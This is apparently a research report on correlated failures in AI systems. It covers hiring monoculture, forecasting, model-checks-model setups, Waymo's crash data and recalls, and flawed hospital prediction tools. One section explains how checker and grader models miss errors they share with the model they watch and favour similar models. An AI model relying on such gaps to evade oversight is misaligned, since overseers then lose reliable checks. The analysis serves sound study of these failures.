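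Training systems on the same data reliably increased this ratio in three standard datasets for studying fairness. Building them on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. How developers adapted the model mattered a lot. Systems failed the same people more often when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged foundation model than when they adjusted the whole model. In the later Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8, so neither explains most of the agreement between models.

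Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied when several firms can train models on the same dataset without every model failing the same person. Their theory separates failures caused by random choices in training, such as the seed, from failures caused by the data. Retraining with new seeds can help when the cause is an unlucky seed. If the learning procedure has a certain kind of stability, the chance that every retrained model fails shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

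But retraining can't supply information that the data lack. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified applicants with unusual careers. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case, every learning method needs more data. Models that different companies train on much the same internet text could have similar gaps, though the theory doesn't measure how common these are.

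### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated ratings would affect job applicants, assuming that each firm interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms decided independently, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interview. When the firms ranked real résumés with a mix of 20 language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all 20 firms had used the same model, 75% would have got no interview, because every firm would have chosen the same quarter of applicants.

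However, 0.3% isn't a sensible target. All the simulated firms were filling the same kind of job, so firms with perfect judgment would also have chosen the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%. The 20% therefore measures how similar the models' rankings were, not how many applicants were rejected by mistake.

The simulation also let firms interview the same few people without running short of staff. In reality, when several firms make offers to one person, all but one have to look further down their lists. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models this effect. The number of jobs in the model is fixed, so monoculture changes who gets hired but not how many. It benefits applicants on average, because an applicant with a high score from the shared algorithm gets offers from every firm and can take the job they like best, whereas separate evaluations would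 bring offers from only some firms.

Firms do worse under monoculture in this model. When many firms evaluate applicants separately, a strong applicant needs a good evaluation from only one, so almost all the best people get jobs. Under monoculture, one unlucky score shuts a strong applicant out at every firm, and a weaker applicant with a lucky score gets a job instead. The average gain doesn't help the strong applicants who are shut out. The model treats the algorithm's errors as random, so it leaves out the harm from an algorithm biased against a particular group.

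Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. As predicted, applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all the firms used the same model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if the firms chose applicants at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest models from five companies. Those five companies' models made errors that were more alike than those of a random mix, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

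### Whether people pick up the models' errors

If people follow advice from models that make similar errors, their own judgments could become more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made forecasts for 568 questions whose answers were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

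That correlation exaggerates how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so the models' errors on the same question all include the same outcome. If half of the events happened, two people who each named a random probability between 40% and 60% for every event would have errors with a correlation of about 0.99. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared bias.

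Spiro then checked whether human forecasts had moved towards the models' after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, human forecasts had moved towards the models', but mostly because both were closer to the truth. Any remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. The forecasters were Metaculus users, who are unusually good at forecasting. The result is therefore little guide to how much people's errors follow those of today's models.

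The biases may instead have passed from people to the models, through the human writing the models learned from. Before ChatGPT, people's forecasts already tended to be most biased on the same topics as the models' (a correlation of 0.87). But there were only five topics, so this could easily be a coincidence.

### Using one model to check another

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers or watch for bad behaviour. The checker is useful only when it doesn't make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the rate is

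*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose a model accepts 10% of false claims and its checker accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, only 0.5% of false claims would get past both. If the checker erred only on claims the model also got wrong, 5% would. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' written answers, which gives 2.1%. The checker is still worth having, since it stops nearly four-fifths of the false claims the model accepts, but a developer who multiplied the two error rates would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of four.

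A checker from another company helps less than one might expect. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims in the different-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in the same-family pairs, and with another way of reading the internal activity, the share was slightly higher for different families. Differences in accuracy mattered more than differences in family.

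A model that grades another model's answers will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake. Even after allowing for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine graders in their experiment favoured models similar to themselves. In one comparison, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

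Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel of nine models was equivalent to, using the same formula as for the chatbot's 3,000 reworded test questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. A panel of similar models could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes, however many it had. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the models were graded against the majority view of 100 people. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

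Majority voting can lower accuracy, because several weaker models can outvote a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

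Chen did find a benefit from diversity when the models were about equally good. In one test, combining answers from three different models was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one. But no method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong, and multiple-choice tests can hide how often that happens. With 52 models and only a few options, some model will usually pick the right answer by luck, and Chen found no science question that all of them got wrong. When models answered 79 of the science questions without seeing the options, there were 10 that no model got right. Most real tasks don't come with a list of options, so a developer who wants to know how much a checker will miss needs to test both models on open-ended tasks with reliable answers and count the errors they share.

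## The driving record of robotaxi fleets

Robotaxis provide evidence that benchmarks can't, because thousands of cars running much the same software have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes crash data for its fleet. It must also report safety defects to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the crash data, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The defect reports describe several faults that thousands of cars shared, at least two of which reappeared after Waymo updated the software.

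### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost 90% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crash rates with a human benchmark, counting every crash regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
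|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, chance could noticeably affect the estimate. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

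To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, and divide by the miles that passenger vehicles drive there. They then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The benchmark for injury crashes is much higher in San Francisco, at 6.71 per million miles, than in Phoenix, at 1.95.

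The human benchmarks count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. Waymo's rate is also per vehicle, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

The researchers use an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and they raise the human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 74%. They don't adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the estimate of unreported crashes can't explain the 95% figure.

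The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that NHTSA requires. The researchers request the police report to decide whether an injury was serious. If it doesn't arrive in time, they list the severity as unknown, so the count of three could rise. They also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data leave out vehicles that weren't touched. For example, they would not count a crash in which a Waymo car made two other drivers swerve into each other.

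### Reviews and criticisms of the comparison

The methods come from three papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo publishes the underlying data so others can repeat the calculation. When Waymo (2026) announced its results up to March, it quoted Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, who said the fleet had driven enough for direct comparisons and that consistent results across cities strengthened the conclusions.

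One objection to the benchmark is that it includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars with fewer safety features. It is useful for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison. Waymo replies that no public data exist for taxi drivers. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared the fleet with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, so newer cars alone probably don't explain the difference. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow.

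Koopman's objection to counting miles driven with old software applies here too, because Waymo combines the results from every version. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. By the rule of three, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it has them less often than human drivers. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, so this would take about three and a half weeks. Waymo could therefore make this comparison for a version that stayed in use for a month, but not for one that was replaced after a week.

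Deaths are harder to assess. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills less often than human drivers do. The fleet's mileage is now close to that, but this doesn't settle the question, because Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately from serious injuries. It considers the mileage too small for a significant result. RAND also used a national death rate that included freeways and country roads. Measuring a death rate as low as the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, by RAND's calculation. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would need another 41 years to reach that total, although a growing fleet would get there sooner.

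Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the collision, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation was, and on whether the software's own fatal crashes would resemble those of people.

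The comparison still excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison. It therefore omits the freeway failures that led to two recalls in 2026. None of those failures ended in a collision, so counting them would not have changed the crash rates.

### Recalls of the whole fleet

A recall of a robotaxi rarely involves taking it to a garage. Waymo owns the cars and can update them remotely, so a recall is mainly a public report of a defect and its remedy. In May 2025, for example, NHTSA acknowledged a recall of 1,212 vehicles whose older software could make them hit chains and gates across a road. Five more recalls followed between December 2025 and November 2026:

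| Filed | Fault | Known events | Vehicles | Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on before a school bus had finished its stop | At least 13, including 12 with police citations | 3,067 | Software update | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after the update |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded road | 1 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Final fix still in development at filing |
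| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 13 | 3,871 | Freeway pause, then software update | Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 | 4,488 | Freeway pause | No final fix by late November |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 1 collision | 4,488 | Software update | Too recent to tell |

The school-bus fault arose from the way a software update affected an existing feature. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had long had this feature, which was meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could wrongly classify itself as being in the way and drive on while the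 bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo released the new version widely only in mid-September, and the first event it knows of happened on September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the regulator opened its own investigation on October 17 because of media reports. Waymo decided on October 30 to issue a special update, and installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17, so some cars kept the old fault longer than others. The last of the 12 citations was on November 14, when some cars may not yet have had the update.

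Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the update. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes in a letter, five of them after Waymo had said the software was fixed. In one, a student was still in the road. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update.

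The update may still have reduced the rate of school-bus incidents, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The fault had been in wide use for only two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was almost a year, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents. NHTSA didn't publish the total, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure, because they depend on someone seeing or filming the car. But the repeated incidents after November 2025 show that the update either missed some cases or left another cause in place.

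The flood recall followed a single event on April 20, 2026, when an empty car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit came to water too deep to cross. The car's sensors detected the danger, but the software only slowed the car, as Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It had no final software remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one.

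NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of its cars driving into freeway construction zones. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

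Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Its new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the update on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the installation on June 29.

### Closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026

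The next freeway incidents led California to ban Waymo cars from state freeways. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, according to recall documents described in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Three cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, on November 5 according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and it drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way. Waymo cars entered closed lanes three more times on November 9.

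California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV reached this conclusion despite corrective measures and restrictions already in place. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every other state too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year.

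On November 19, Waymo filed a recall for the closed-lane fault. It said that the fault had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a remedy. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until it has one.

Waymo filed the recall over police hand signals the same day. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car had followed an officer's directions at a junction, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. A person would usually remember the officer was there. Waymo had finished updating the fleet on November 6, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

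News reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls covered. The recall documents that Rivers describes give 4,488, across the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, as does Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the figure from the June recall, so it was probably carried over.

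It is unclear whether the autumn fault was the same as the one in June. In both cases, cars drove into closed parts of a freeway. But Waymo attributes the autumn events only to "unusual circumstances", so the software may have gone wrong in a new way. Knowing whether it did would help engineers tell whether the June update failed or fixed only part of a larger problem.

### When many cars meet the same difficulty

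Of the 24 freeway events listed in the June and November recalls, 15 happened on three days: five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Independent mistakes would rarely cluster like this. Several cars probably reached the same closure and, as identical copies of one system, responded in the same way.

Human drivers can also follow one another into a badly marked closure, so their errors aren't fully independent either. But a driver who notices the mistake may brake or turn on the hazard lights, and others may be more careful for the rest of the day. In Waymo's fleet, a correction had to come from the company. Its safety committee met only a day after the events in both April and May, but by then five cars had made the mistake in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area.

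A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 affected many more cars at once. A fire at an electrical substation left about 130,000 customers without power and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less.

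One car at a junction without power would probably have caused no trouble. The failure arose because all the cars depended on the same remote staff. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. About eight people can keep up. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, the company needs about 83 people. Testing one car, however thoroughly, would not reveal this problem.

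### A low average and shared corner cases

Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so far below those of human drivers if its cars couldn't handle difficult situations. This is a good argument when the situations are common. A fleet driving millions of miles a week regularly encounters pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights, so a serious weakness in handling them would raise its crash rates.

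The argument is much weaker for rare situations. The school-bus fault covered by the 2025 recall caused no collisions, so it doesn't appear in the crash rates. If all 12 of the cited events had ended in a serious injury, Waymo would have had about 15 serious crashes instead of three, which is still 74% fewer than the benchmark. The fleet would have been much safer on average than human drivers, even with a fault that seriously injured a dozen children in two months.

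The crash data are good evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars on these streets reduces injuries overall. The recalls show that the cars also shared faults in specific situations, some of which put particular people at risk, such as children leaving a school bus or workers repairing a freeway. These findings are compatible because an average can improve while a small group becomes worse off, as with the seasonal workers in the benefits example.

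It isn't clear that either group became worse off. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and crash into construction zones. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the recall report gives no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus and the number of times they passed one. The company could probably calculate both numbers from its own records, since its cars' sensors record far more detail than police reports do.

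### Keeping cars away from what they can't handle

After the flood and each group of freeway events, Waymo restricted the conditions in which its cars could drive. The main advantage of this remedy is that it works even when nobody knows why the software fails, since a car that stays off freeways can't drive into a closed freeway lane. Waymo restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the event, whereas the school-bus update took 18 days after the decision to reach the last car.

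The restriction works only if the company recognises the dangerous condition before a car meets it. Freeways are easy to identify because they are on the map. Floods are harder, since Waymo has to rely on weather information and on knowing which roads tend to flood. School buses can stop on almost any residential street, so to avoid them entirely Waymo would have to withdraw from much of a city at certain times of day.

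Waymo's record is less reassuring about when to lift a restriction. The company limited freeway driving in April and made changes, but seven of its cars entered a construction zone in May. It limited freeway driving again and, in June, updated the software. There were 11 more events in the autumn, the first of them 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. If nothing similar happened in between, the update would have seemed successful all summer.

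A quiet period can be misleading. The 11 autumn events happened over 40 days, or one every 3.6 days on average. If they were independent and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, 11 days without an event would be good evidence of an improvement, by the rule of three. But the events come in groups, and they depend on where construction crews are working and how they place their cones. Two quiet weeks might only mean that no car met a difficult closure. The number of closures that cars handled correctly would be better evidence than the number of days without an event.

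Restrictions also have drawbacks. Passengers who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may drive themselves, take a taxi with a human driver or take a longer robotaxi trip on city streets. If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is as large on freeways as on surface streets, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents, even though it protects road workers. Checking this requires comparing Waymo with human drivers on freeways, and the ban slows the accumulation of the freeway miles needed to do so.

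According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and carrying passengers. Evidence that a new fix works will therefore have to come from simulations, closed tracks, cars with a person at the wheel, or freeways in other states.

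## Studies of prediction systems in hospitals and health insurance

A missed diagnosis is harder to spot than a robotaxi driving into a closed lane, because the patient may look just like those a prediction system was right not to flag. Hospitals and insurers have used such systems for years to decide who gets attention, extra help or payment. Outside researchers found serious faults in two widely used systems only after these were in service. In both cases, the developer's test had measured success in a way that hid the fault.

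### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software for more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It calculated a risk score for each patient every few minutes, and hundreds of hospitals set it to alert staff when the score was high. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

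In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their own test, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

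*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a system catches. The model caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 33%. *Alert burden* is the work that alerts create for staff. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Alerting on a random 18% of patients would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by much.

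Many of the 843 patients were already getting treatment. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, only 183 of the patients the model identified had not received antibiotics in time. That is one such patient for every 38 with an alert.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan team used definitions closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich's *Research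 suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh didn't think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but thought its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

Epic's model was a fairly simple formula with fixed weights, far easier to inspect than a neural network. Epic could read every weight, but its own test was still misleading about how useful the alerts would be.

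### Predicting what clinicians already knew

A later Michigan study measured how much the model depended on clinicians' own suspicions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 hospital stays and scored the same model three times, each time ignoring more of its later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
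|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient, since sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all hospital stays. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score. Relying on such prescriptions is a form of shortcut learning, and a held-out test with Epic's labels wouldn't expose it, because the shortcut also helps predict those labels.

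The score dropped partly because hospitals know less about a patient early in a stay. The score of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the Epic model's score fell further, and in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had ordered something before the patient met the criteria.

Conditions in hospitals also changed when Covid-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with those in the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The researchers didn't check how many alerts were correct, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the increase may have been justified. Nurses at the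 University of Michigan still found the number of alerts excessive, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

Tests elsewhere also gave poor results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports one such test at two county emergency departments in Texas.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, which each health system can adjust using data from its own past patients, and a newer definition of sepsis, called Sepsis-3. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition hadn't existed when the company developed the first version (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

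The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems while it was in use, with the old version running silently on the same patients. They set the cut-off at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases:

| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Cut-off score needed |
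|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at these sites, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it does more than flag patients whom clinicians already suspect of having it.

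The differences between sites matter to any hospital considering the model, because a cut-off of 35 catches 60% of sepsis cases at MetroHealth but would catch fewer at Michigan. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases, although staff may find it easier to recognise patients who are already so ill when they arrive.

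*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The model's AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports and 0.85 under the one used for public health statistics. At the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it detected 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 21% of visits. Of the flagged patients, 11% had sepsis.

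The overall AUC of 0.89 is high in large part because many patients without sepsis were easy to identify. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. The 2021 Michigan study covered admitted patients, so comparing its AUC of 0.63 with the new 0.89 overstates the improvement. The side-by-side test at four health systems is a fairer comparison.

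Better predictions don't necessarily save lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes with either version of Epic's model. In it, Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after alerts from the original version began, and reported that the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterward. But they identified the patients by billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would fall even if treatment didn't improve. Wong and colleagues write that three competing systems, COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch, have generally had higher reported accuracy than Epic's new version, though on different patients.

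Hospitals replace a prediction model one organisation at a time, whereas Waymo can update its whole fleet within weeks. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Predicting costs instead of need

The second case involves a system that did its assigned task well. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using 2013 to 2015 records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

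The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

Sicker people usually cost more, but predicted cost understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients'. At the same level of health, measured by the number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination had kept some of them from getting care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to have the same predicted cost, and so the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for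 White patients. Some White patients above the cut-off were healthier than Black patients below it.

The software didn't use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A developer who checked the predictions against real costs would have found nothing wrong, no matter how many patients the test included. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because the costs themselves were unequal.

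To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used the patients' actual health, which no software can know in advance. The researchers therefore also trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different things:

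| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the number of Black patients selected, and the model still identified expensive patients fairly well. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might prefer the first row, so the choice depends partly on the programme's purpose.

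The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a future version.

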